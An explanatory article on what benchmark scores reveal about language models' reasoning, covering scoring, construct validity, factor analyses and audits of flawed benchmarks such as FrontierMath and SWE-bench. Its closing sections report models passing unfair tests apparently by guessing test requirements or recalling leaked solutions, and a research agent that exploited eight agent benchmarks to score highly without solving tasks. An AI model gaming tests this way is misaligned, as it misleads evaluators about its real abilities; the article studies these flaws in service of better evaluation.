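# What AI benchmarks can and cannot show about a model's reasoning and its internal stability

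## How a benchmark score is made and what people infer from it

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring a model's answers. Developers run different models on the same set and compare the results.

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) describes three parts of a benchmark. A test dataset pairs each input with the desired output, a task is the problem the dataset represents, and a metric summarizes the model's successes and failures, usually as a single number. The most common metric for language models is aggregate accuracy, the share of a benchmark's questions that the model answers correctly. Companies publish these numbers when they release and market a model. Regulators rely on them too, and under the EU AI Act benchmarks will help decide which general-purpose models are classed as a systemic risk.

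People often take a high score on mathematics or logic questions as a sign that a model reasons well. To judge whether that inference is sound, we need to know how a language model produces an answer and how an evaluator scores it.

### How a language model answers

A language model continues text one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word, part of a word or a few digits, from a fixed vocabulary of many thousands. The model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights, and they stay the same while the model answers.

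A model first turns each token into a list of numbers, then passes that list through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new list for the token from the previous layer's lists for that token and the tokens before it. Each of these lists is called a hidden state. In *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, Furuya and Tanimura (2026) write the hidden state at generation step t and layer l as hₜˡ, where layer 0 represents the token before any layer has processed it. The hidden states for a complete answer form a grid with one column for each token and one row for each layer.

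From the last layer's hidden state for the latest token, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into token probabilities, the probabilities of each possible next piece of text. After "7 × 12 =" it might give "84" a probability of 0.97 and spread the rest over everything else. Sampling is the step that picks one token from this distribution. A setting called the temperature controls how much chance the less likely tokens get. If zᵢ is the score of token i and τ is the temperature, the probability of that token is

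pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / τ)

If two candidate tokens have scores of 2 and 1, their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27 at temperature 1, and 0.88 and 0.12 at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, the program always picks the most probable token. The program then adds the chosen token to the text, and the model computes the next distribution from the longer text.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, put this loop into two equations:

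hₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ, xₜ)  and  pₜ = g(hₜ)

Here hₜ is the model's internal state at step t, xₜ is the token it emits and pₜ is the distribution over next tokens. Each emitted token feeds back into the state, so a small early disturbance can grow as the answer continues.

In the standard language model design, with fixed weights and exact arithmetic, the token at a position and the tokens before it fully determine the hidden state there. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) and *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) both start from this fact. Chance enters only when the program samples a token. Two runs that pick the same tokens therefore go through the same hidden states, and anyone who has the weights and the complete text can recompute them.

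The rule has some exceptions in practice because computers round numbers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that the model Qwen3-235B gave 80 different replies when it was run 1,000 times on the same prompt at temperature 0. Servers process many requests together, and the number of requests changes the order in which a server adds numbers, which changes how the results are rounded. With software that kept the order constant, all 1,000 replies were identical.

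A model's chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps it writes before its final answer. A prompt can ask for these steps, for example with "think step by step". A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, and users can typically adjust how much it writes through a setting called reasoning effort. A chain of thought is text made of tokens, so even a complete one doesn't include the hidden states the model computed while writing it.

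### From one question to a score

Here is an invented question: "Pencils come in boxes of 12. Mara buys 7 boxes and gives away 15 pencils. How many pencils does she have left?" The reference answer is 69.

An evaluator first puts the question into a prompt, perhaps with an instruction to reason step by step and to put the final number in a box. The evaluator also chooses a temperature, a level of reasoning effort and the number of attempts, all of which can change the result. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice guide from nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to document these choices and notes that more reasoning effort generally raises performance. The result does not cover wordings or settings that the evaluator did not choose. For example, "Mara has seven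 dozen pencils and gives away 15" calls for the same calculation as the benchmark question, but the benchmark does not include that wording.

Suppose the model replies that 7 × 12 = 84 and 84 − 15 = 69, and ends with "Mara has 69 pencils left from her 7 boxes", with a box drawn around the 69. The reply is roughly 50 tokens long. In a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, which is ordinary for a small open model, generating those tokens produces about 6.5 million hidden-state numbers and 50 full sets of token probabilities. A typical evaluation program stores only the text.

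Next the program has to find the answer in the text, and evaluators use different rules for this. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) applies its rules in order. The program takes the last boxed expression if there is one. Otherwise it tries the text after a phrase such as "final answer", and then any value that code in the reply returns or prints. If every rule fails, it records no answer. For the school-mathematics benchmark GSM8K, Chen and colleagues take the last number in the output. On the reply above, the first method extracts the boxed 69, which is right, and the second extracts the 7 in "7 boxes", which is wrong.

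Benchmarks usually count a response as wrong if the grading program cannot find an answer in it. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026), a comparison of small models on mathematics, sorts responses into correct answers, wrong answers, extraction failures (the model wrote something, but the program found no usable answer in it) and hard failures such as a timeout or a crash. Its accuracy figure counts both kinds of failure as incorrect, so that figure alone cannot distinguish a formatting problem from an arithmetical one. As a safeguard, *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on mathematics competitions, also uses a language model to compare each final answer with the reference answer. A person reads the response if the language model's result differs from the extraction program's.

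The program then compares the extracted 69 with the reference 69 and records a 1 because they match. The working doesn't affect the score. A reply of "69" alone would also score 1, as would a reply that said "7 × 12 = 82, and 82 − 13 = 69", in which two mistakes cancel out.

Averaging comes last. If the model makes k attempts at each of n questions, and sᵢⱼ is 1 when attempt j at question i is correct and 0 otherwise, then

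accuracy = (1 / nk) Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ

The average no longer shows which questions the model got right or how consistently it got them right. For example, two models might each attempt four questions eight times. Model A is right every time on three questions and never on the fourth, while model B is right on six of the eight attempts at every question. Both have 24 correct attempts out of 32, an accuracy of 75%. But under pass@8, which counts a question as correct if any of the eight attempts succeeds, model A scores 75% and model B scores 100%. A majority vote gives the same two scores. For this reason, the guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science treats the choice of aggregation method as part of what an evaluation measures.

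An average score doesn't show how consistently models perform on a task. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, evaluated 22 models for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The institute's summary, NIST's *New Report*, describes a set of models that averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether logical arguments are valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent when given the same question again, but their performance varied more from one question to another.

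Much of the information that could restore such detail never reaches people who read the score. The International Network's guide says mean accuracy is insufficient on its own and recommends that evaluators keep full logs of inputs and outputs. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) reviews 52 studies of evaluation practice and reports agreement that communication and reporting are weak. Even complete logs would contain text and settings but not the model's hidden states.

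### Four claims that a score is used to support

Suppose a model gets 170 of 200 questions like Mara's right, a score of 85%. People use such a figure to support four claims, each stronger than the last:

1. The model answered these questions.
2. It can answer questions of this kind.
3. It does so by reasoning.
4. Its reasoning process is stable.

The score shows almost directly that the model answered these questions correctly, as long as the reference answers are right and the program extracted the model's answers properly. Keller and colleagues call the model's performance on these questions benchmark accuracy and distinguish it from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential questions similar to those in the benchmark.

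The claim about questions of this kind concerns generalized accuracy, the model's accuracy on all such questions. It covers a question about 9 boxes of 14 pencils as well as one about 7 boxes of 12. The 200 questions are therefore a sample from a larger set, which makes the uncertainty greater. With one attempt per question, the usual calculation gives a 95% margin of about five percentage points on either side of the 85%, assuming that the questions represent their kind fairly. NIST points out that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

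"Reasoning" refers to how the model reached its answers, which a count of correct answers does not show. A model might reach the answer 69 by multiplying and subtracting, or because its training data held a nearly identical exercise. The glossary of the International Network's guide uses "mathematical reasoning" as its example of a measurement construct, an abstract concept that nobody can measure directly. A benchmark's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the ability that people say it measures. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) finds some irony in researchers using benchmark scores to make broad claims about general intelligence, because benchmarks of this type originally drew researchers away from such claims and towards narrow, well-defined problems. Drawing on the theory of testing, the paper argues that a more abstract inference depends on stronger conditions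 and so needs more evidence.

Stability is a further requirement because it concerns how the computation proceeds. Two models that both solved Mara's problem by genuine calculation would each score 1, even if one proceeded evenly from 84 to 69 and the other switched abruptly between several candidate calculations before settling on the right one.

*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that a benchmark result can support several limited inferences without supporting the chain that someone builds from them. Suppose one study shows that a model gets new word problems right, and another, using different problems, shows that the steps it writes are usually valid. Even if both findings are sound, it does not follow that the valid steps produced the right answers.

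### Three kinds of instability

"Unstable" has several meanings in writing about language models, and the evidence for one of them is easily taken for evidence of another.

| Term | What stays the same | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run-to-run variation | The question, word for word | The answer, when someone asks again | The model answers 69 the first time and 71 the second. |
| Sensitivity to irrelevant changes | The problem to be solved | The answer, after a change to the input that should not matter | The model answers 69, but 64 once the question mentions that five of the pencils are green. |
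| Internal instability | The question and the run | The model's internal processing during that one answer, abruptly or erratically | Halfway through a reply that ends in 69, the hidden states shift sharply and then settle. |

Run-to-run variation comes from sampling and rounding, so an evaluator can remove it by setting the temperature to 0 and controlling the order of the arithmetic. The model can still be sensitive to irrelevant changes, returning 69 every time for one wording and 64 every time for the other. *Position* (2025), which argues that evaluations should rest on an explicit theory of capability, notes that modern AI systems are markedly sensitive even to changes not designed to mislead them.

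A model can be internally unstable without showing either of these. At temperature 0 and with exact arithmetic, a sharp shift in the hidden states would recur identically on every run, and the answer could still be 69 each time. Chen and colleagues also distinguish abrupt change within a single answer from variability across several samples. Internal instability covers such abrupt change whether or not the answer is wrong. It has no standard measure, and each study defines its own.

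### The argument under examination

A model can score well on a benchmark while its internal processing is unstable. The score cannot reveal this instability because it is computed only from the text the model returns. The same limit applies to any other measure based only on that text.

The premises appear in two papers from 2026. In February, Chen and colleagues called final-answer accuracy "retrospective" because evaluators typically measure a reasoning failure only at the end of an answer, although many begin as a breakdown partway through. In May, Furuya and Tanimura of Hitachi wrote that the prevailing output-based tools are valuable for verification but "leave the internal computation unobserved".

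The two papers differ on what counts as output. Furuya and Tanimura include the scores behind the token probabilities among the output-based tools, along with a model's stated certainty and the agreement between its repeated answers. Chen and colleagues use token probabilities as evidence about the model's internal state, and describe them as the only trace of it that an outsider can observe. Strictly defined, an output-level metric uses only the text a model returns, over one run or many. Token probabilities are not part of that text, so the argument could hold for every output-level metric without settling what token probabilities can reveal.

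## Whether a benchmark measures reasoning

A high score is evidence of reasoning only if the benchmark has construct validity. Psychologists developed ways to check this for human tests long before language models existed. Researchers now apply the same methods to benchmarks by examining how designers build them and by comparing many models' scores on many benchmarks.

### Construct validity in psychology

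Reasoning, like anxiety, is a construct, so nobody can check a test of it directly, the way an employer can check a typing test by watching someone type. In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed validating tests of constructs by looking at the whole pattern of relations between the test and other observations. For instance, if a theory holds that anxiety rises before an examination, then scores on an anxiety test should rise then too.

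The psychologist Samuel Messick argued that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself. The same 200 questions about pencils could be good evidence that a model can do school arithmetic but poor evidence that it can reason in general.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) lists several kinds of evidence that bear on construct validity, including content validity, the degree to which a test covers all the important aspects of a construct. Questions like Mara's require a model to choose the right operations and carry them out in order, but not to draw conclusions from a set of rules, notice that information is missing or work out what caused an event, all of which people also call reasoning. Coverage can be narrow even within arithmetic. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand because students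 take it without calculators. Bean and colleagues point out that success on those questions would not predict performance with larger numbers.

Convergent validity means that tests of the same construct give similar results. If word problems and logic puzzles both measure reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other. Discriminant validity means that tests of different constructs give less similar results. Suppose models' scores on word problems correlated as strongly with their scores on history trivia as with their scores on logic puzzles. The word problems and logic puzzles would still give similar results, but we would have no grounds for saying that both measure a reasoning ability distinct from whatever helps with trivia.

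Two tests can also give similar results because they use the same method. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske recommended measuring each of several traits with several methods, so that a researcher can tell whether scores correlate because of the trait or because of a shared method, such as multiple choice.

### How designers define and sample what they measure

Raji, Bender and colleagues applied this idea to AI in a 2021 position paper, *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. They observed that researchers treat top scores on a few influential benchmarks as progress towards flexible, general AI, and argued that benchmarks framed as "general" in this way have problems with construct validity. The framing is hard to defend on grounds of content validity, because a finite set of questions would have to represent every kind of task that a general system might face.

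To measure how common such problems are, Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189 papers, and the language model GPT-4o mini narrowed these to 522 based on their titles and abstracts. Then 29 expert reviewers examined the 522 and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

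The reviewers coded each paper for the phenomenon the benchmark is meant to measure, the task, the metric and the claims the paper draws from the results. For GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the reference answer. Reasoning was the phenomenon in 18.5% of the benchmarks, compared with 8.1% for alignment and 5.7% for code generation.

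The reviewers found a definition of the phenomenon the benchmark was meant to measure in 78.2% of the papers. They judged 47.8% of these definitions to be contested, meaning that the term has many possible definitions or no clear one, although the counts in the paper's appendix (225 contested and 203 widely agreed) would put that share slightly above half. Most of the phenomena (61.2%) combined several abilities, so improvement in any one of them could raise the score.

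Convenience sampling, which means taking questions from datasets that are easy to obtain, supplied all the questions for 12.3% of the benchmarks and some of the questions for another 27.0%. Only 17.1% used any random sampling. Only 16.0% of the papers gave uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when they compared models. About half (53.4%) offered some evidence that their benchmark was valid, and only 35.2% compared their results with those of other benchmarks for similar phenomena, which is a test of convergent validity.

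The reviewers also recorded what a grader needs to compute each score. In 422 cases the model's responses were enough, and in 32 the grader needed further access to the model, such as the scores behind its token probabilities. Almost all of these benchmarks therefore use output-level metrics.

Some of these percentages are uncertain because reviewers often disagreed. Pairs of reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 papers, and the team measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The average over all questions was 0.52. Agreement was only 0.12 on the sampling method and 0.07 on whether a paper defined its phenomenon, a question on which the two reviewers gave the same answer for 54% of the papers. Experts' disagreement about whether a paper contains a definition may be a sign that the papers describe their subject loosely, but it makes the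 78.2% a rough figure. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without publishing at a conference.

Bean and colleagues end with eight recommendations, and they show how to use them by assessing GSM8K.

| Recommendation | Assessment of GSM8K by Bean and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | The definition is clear, but nobody has separated the two skills it names, reading comprehension and logical reasoning. |
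| Measure the phenomenon and only the phenomenon | Arithmetic slips can lower the score. The designers gave their own model a calculator but did not build one into the benchmark. |
| Construct a representative dataset for the task | Question writers started from varied prompts and people checked the results. Reworded versions of the questions would help. |
| Acknowledge limitations of reusing datasets | The questions were new, so this problem does not arise. |
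| Prepare for contamination | The benchmark needs a set of unpublished questions and a marker string that makes leaked copies easy to find. |
| Use statistical methods to compare models | The sample is large, and the designers report several runs with standard deviations. |
| Conduct an error analysis | The designers did not conduct one, though later researchers did. |
| Justify construct validity | The designers explain how their questions improve on earlier sets, but not how school mathematics relates to logical reasoning in general. |

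They conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a measure of performance on school mathematics. They have reservations about readers extending the result from mathematics problems to logical reasoning, and this closely follows Messick's point. The questions are the same under both interpretations, but the second needs evidence that the benchmark's designers did not supply.

### Estimating abilities from many scores

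Even a well-defined benchmark with carefully sampled questions might measure something other than reasoning. Researchers can test for this by collecting the scores of many models on many benchmarks and asking how few underlying abilities would account for them. The simplest tool is a latent factor model:

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one model's benchmark scores, and f is a shorter list of its abilities, which statisticians call factors. L is a table of loadings, numbers that describe how strongly each factor affects each benchmark. The last term, e, holds errors specific to each benchmark, such as those from confusing instructions. Only the scores are known, so a program estimates the rest by finding values that account for the correlations between benchmarks.

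Suppose a word-problem benchmark has a loading of 0.8 on the first factor and 0.1 on the second, while a history quiz has loadings of 0.1 and 0.9. A model whose factor values are 1 and −0.5 should score 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.75 on the word problems and 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.35 on the quiz, measured in standard deviations from the average model. If logic puzzles also load heavily on the first factor, that is convergent evidence that they share an ability with word problems. The history quiz's low loading on that factor is discriminant evidence. The researcher, not the program, decides whether "reasoning" is a good name for a factor by looking at which benchmarks load on it.

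The method comes from research on people, and it is harder to apply to language models because developers choose how many weights each model has. Models with more weights tend to do better on almost everything, so in a group of small and large models, even scores on unrelated benchmarks will correlate. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading ability for a similar reason, because both increase with age. A factor model that doesn't account for size may attribute the correlation between benchmark scores to a general ability.

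Kearns (2026), a co-author of the review of 445 benchmarks, argues in his Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, that earlier studies made this mistake. One of these, by Ilić and Gignac (2024), covered 591 models and found a factor that loaded on every benchmark and accounted for 65.6% of the variance in scores. They called it "artificial general ability", but Kearns considers it a stand-in for model size. In Ilić and Gignac's own analysis, however, size explained only 25% of the factor's variation.

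Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, includes size explicitly. It estimates each ability as

f = w log n + ε

where n is the number of weights in the model, w describes how much each ability grows with size, and ε is the part of the ability that size does not explain. A large model can then be weak for its size, and a small one strong.

The second change is to the scores. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions has a floor at the level of guessing and a ceiling at 100%, so the same gain in ability produces a smaller change in accuracy near either end. Kearns corrects for this by replacing each accuracy B with a value based on log[(B − c) / (1 − B)], where c is the accuracy that guessing would give. With four options, c is 0.25, so an improvement from 50% to 60% adds 0.56 to the transformed score, while an improvement from 85% to 95% adds 1.25.

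Kearns fitted these models to the results of 4,395 openly available language models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark whose tasks range from logical deduction to detecting sarcasm. In the ordinary factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the tasks' shared variance. In the structured capabilities model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the single dominant factor was an illusion produced by the size of the language models.

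His other results make that conclusion doubtful. He fitted a version that used the transformed scores but left out size, and its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same split. The transformation seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and adding size seems to have made little further difference. The version without size also matched the data slightly better, although the version with size did better on two standard criteria that penalise complexity.

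Model size explains only part of the correlation between tasks. When Kearns subtracted the scores that size alone would predict, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still substantial. Models that do well for their size on one task tend to do well for their size on the others.

Kearns also tested whether the abilities he had estimated could predict models' scores on a task left out of the analysis. He used the lower-scoring 80% of models to learn how the abilities relate to that task, then predicted the scores of the remaining models. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for an existing method and 3.561 for a prediction from model size alone. His method did better than the existing one on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). About 70% of the gap between the two methods' average errors comes from a single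 task about the timing of events.

None of Kearns's factors neatly matches what people call reasoning, and tasks that a designer might label "reasoning" are spread across different factors. The first factor loads most strongly on tasks such as counting objects, working out dates and recommending films. The second loads moderately on logical deduction and spotting fallacies, but strongly on sarcasm, humour and judgements about causes. The third covers tasks that require a model to track changes over several steps, such as following objects as people swap them.

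These groupings are provisional. Kearns interpreted the factors after the program found them, rather than testing a theory stated in advance. All the questions were multiple choice. The leaderboard that supplied the results stopped accepting models in March 2025, and its maintainers said that its benchmarks did not assess the reasoning abilities of newer models. A different test of validity might also give a different answer. *Quantifying construct validity* uses two standards, how well a set of factors fits the scores and how well it predicts new ones, and these can conflict. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports such a conflict for benchmarks of economic tasks.

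### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison of 53 models on 56 benchmarks, including tests of safety as well as ability. The team sorted the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias or refusal of harmful requests. They excluded four benchmarks on which the models' scores were too close together and four on which formatting problems distorted the rankings, which left 48.

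The researchers compared how each pair of benchmarks ranked the models, using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for reversed orders. Benchmarks for the same ability usually ranked models similarly, but many benchmarks for the same safety property did not. The correlations were often close to zero or negative among tests of bias, among tests of refusal and among tests of whether a model can recognise unsafe content.

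BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes, and DecodingTrust, a broader set of trustworthiness tests, both have parts about gender and parts about race. Two tests that measure the same bias should rank models similarly, but in the comparison, parts of the same benchmark generally gave more similar rankings than parts of different benchmarks about the same group. A model's rank thus depended more on the benchmark than on the type of bias tested. Desai and colleagues note that weak correlations do not prove that the tests are badly made, because "bias" may cover several distinct things.

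Reasoning benchmarks rank models in much the same order as one another, but also in much the same order as knowledge benchmarks. Their agreement therefore doesn't show that they measure reasoning separately from knowledge.

The team checked this with answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they predicted which questions each model would get right, first assuming the model had one ability for both benchmarks and then assuming it had a separate ability for each. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that the method gives a higher chance of success to a correct answer than to an incorrect one. If two benchmarks measure different things, using separate abilities should noticeably improve the predictions.

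| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Two knowledge benchmarks | 0.002 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| Two reasoning benchmarks | 0.016 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Treating two benchmarks as measuring separate abilities helped slightly less when one tested reasoning and the other tested knowledge than when both tested reasoning. On this evidence, a word-problem test and a medical knowledge test are about as similar as two reasoning tests. The last row shows that the method can detect a difference when there is one. Over-refusal benchmarks measure whether a model refuses harmless requests, and models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones.

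A benchmark can also measure reasoning when its designers meant it to measure something else. One question in BBQ, a bias benchmark, says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The options are John, Maria and "not answerable", and the last is correct because the passage does not say. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to rankings on the reasoning benchmarks than to those on the other bias benchmarks; the average correlation was 0.15 higher (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Sanmi Koyejo, a co-author of the study, explains in the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid that a prejudiced model that recognises the trick will choose the neutral answer and pass, while an unprejudiced model that misreads the question may fail. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

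Campbell and Fiske's concern about method also applies here. In a comparison limited to reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, two benchmarks were more likely to rank models similarly if they measured the same concept, but sharing a format had about twice the effect. For example, a multiple-choice refusal test grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with refusal tests that had models write a full reply.

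One reason not to conclude that reasoning and knowledge are the same ability in language models is that the study did not control for general ability, as its authors acknowledge. If larger or better-trained models do better on everything, reasoning and knowledge benchmarks will rank models similarly even if they test different abilities. Kearns's analysis suggests that controlling for size would weaken the correlations but not remove them.

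The second is how the models had to answer. On multiple-choice benchmarks, the team limited each reply to five tokens and told the models to give only a letter. Several of the reasoning benchmarks used this format, including questions from the American law school admission test. Five tokens leave no room for a written chain of thought, so scores may depend more on quick recognition than they would if models could write out their steps. The finding held for models from before and after October 2024, but both groups faced the same limit.

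### What rankings can show

Benchmarks have guided AI research for decades despite these weaknesses. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on them, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). He thinks they are fundamentally broken but fixable, and has studied why they produced progress anyway.

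Part of the explanation may be that progress often requires only a comparison. In 2012 an eight-layer neural network beat every other program at classifying images on the ImageNet benchmark, and Quanta Magazine credits this result with starting the deep learning revolution. Researchers needed to know which approach was better, so they did not have to agree on what the score meant for vision in general. A ranking can be correct even if the scores are too high or too low, as long as the error affects all the competitors similarly.

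There is some evidence that model rankings can stay similar even when scores change. Desai and colleagues compared their results with those of HELM, an earlier large evaluation, on 14 shared benchmarks. HELM showed models a few worked examples before each question and used temperature 0, while Desai and colleagues gave no examples and used temperature 1. Scores differed, sometimes by a lot, but on ten of the benchmarks the models ranked in largely the same order, with an average correlation of 0.74. On the other four, the average correlation was 0.25, because many models gave replies that the grading program could not match to the reference answer. Only three models appeared in both studies, and three models can be ranked in just six ways. Still, the comparison suggests that rankings stay similar when a change of settings affects all models alike, but not when it affects some much more than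 others.

Even a reliable ranking provides little evidence about reasoning. If three models score 90%, 80% and 70% on familiar problems and 60%, 50% and 40% on altered versions, their ranking stays the same even though each model lost 30 points. All three might have relied on shortcuts that didn't work on the altered problems. A ranking also doesn't show which ability produced it. Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks put models in much the same order, so a model could top a reasoning leaderboard because of its reasoning, its knowledge or a general advantage such as size. Researchers calculate rankings from the same answers as the scores, so a ranking adds no information about how a model reached those answers.

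## Faulty questions, unreliable graders and test settings

Even the most modest of the four claims, that the model answered these questions, can be false. Audits in 2026 found many faulty questions and unfair tests in several leading benchmarks. The software that runs the test can also change a score by tens of points while the model's weights stay the same.

### Errors in the questions

Suppose 10 of the 200 questions like Mara's, or 5%, have a wrong reference answer. The answer key for Mara's question, for example, might list 99 because its author added the 15 pencils instead of subtracting them. A model that answers all 200 questions correctly would then get 190 marks, or 95%.

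The errors also make it harder to tell good models apart. If model X answers 198 of 200 questions correctly, including the ten with a wrong key, it gets 188 marks, or 94%. Model Y answers only 184 correctly, but on eight of the ten faulty questions it gives the same wrong answer as the key. It gets 182 marks on the sound questions and eight on the faulty ones, so it scores 95% and ranks above model X. In general, if a share e of the reference answers is wrong, a score of s is compatible with any true accuracy from s − e to s + e, up to 100%. With e at 5%, a model that scores 93% could be right anywhere from 88% to 98% of the time.

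Errors in an answer key usually lower scores when a model has to write out a number, because the model will rarely match a wrong answer by accident. They can raise the score of a model that makes the same mistake as the key's author or that saw the key in training.

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Mathematicians reviewed every problem, and Epoch AI's early estimate, from a second review of a random subsample, was that about 1 in 20 needed correction. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the June 2026 update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

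The early estimate came from a random sample, so it should have been roughly right if the reviewers could spot the errors. They probably missed many, because a typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve and checking someone else's answer may take nearly as long.

In Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems. If each error caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62% on the original set. The corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar, according to *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch's posts by the news tracker Backlist.

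Programming benchmarks usually have no answer key, so SWE-bench Verified, one of the best known, grades solutions by running tests on them. Each of its 500 problems comes from a real repair to one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the fault and the code from before the repair, and has to change the code without seeing the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed, while others check that the rest of the program still works. A solution scores only if it passes all of them.

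OpenAI selected the 500 problems in 2024 from a larger set of 1,699, after three experts had independently reviewed each one. Many faults survived. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the problems, with at least six engineers reviewing each. At least 59.4% had serious flaws:

- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and required a particular way of writing the solution. One problem asks for a tool to read Python's type hints, but its tests look for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions.
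- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things that the description did not ask for. One original repair fixed three faults. The problem describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited and cannot be extended to the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose these problems because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts, and tests that reject correct solutions make such failures more likely. If a 500-problem benchmark contained 50 impossible problems, and a model failed those and 90 of the 450 sound ones, an audit of its 140 failures would show that 36% were impossible, compared with 10% of the whole benchmark.

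The audit found about 82 flawed problems, so at least about 16% of the 500 are flawed, and any flaws among the other 362 would raise that share. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* cites an earlier estimate of 5 to 10% for the whole set. That is below the audit's minimum, so Epoch either used a stricter definition of an error or missed some. An audit of failures is unlikely to find tests that accept wrong solutions, because models tend to pass those problems.

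OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, their tests and models' attempts to solve them. In one review of the flagged tasks, AI agents (language models that can use tools and act over many steps) investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public tasks. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%.

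Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, audited the whole set and judged 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. This range is compatible with OpenAI's figure, which also includes tasks with tests that are too lenient.

Both of OpenAI's reviews of SWE-bench Pro found that roughly a quarter of the benchmark was broken, even leaving out tasks whose main fault was lenient tests. A model that failed all of those broken tasks could score at most about 77%, but models had already reached 80.3%. Some models must therefore have passed tasks with unfair tests, perhaps by guessing what the tests required or by remembering the original repair. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible, and that every frontier model it checked had seen some of the problems or solutions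 in training.

### Errors in grading

Lenient tests raise scores. OpenAI's engineers named them as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, compared with 4.1% in the review by agents. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had the software projects' maintainers judge solutions that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected about half, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions.

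Not all of those solutions were wrong, since a maintainer may refuse working code that is hard to read. The agents, which dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, also didn't get the chance a human programmer would have to revise their work after comments, so METR does not treat the result as a fundamental limit on what they can do.

A high score on some benchmarks is not enough to establish that an agent can do the tasks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes an agent that researchers built to exploit weaknesses in eight benchmarks for AI agents. It scored 100% on six of them, about 98% on the seventh and 73% on the eighth without solving a single task. Because the agent was built for this purpose, its results do not mean that other high scores on these benchmarks are false.

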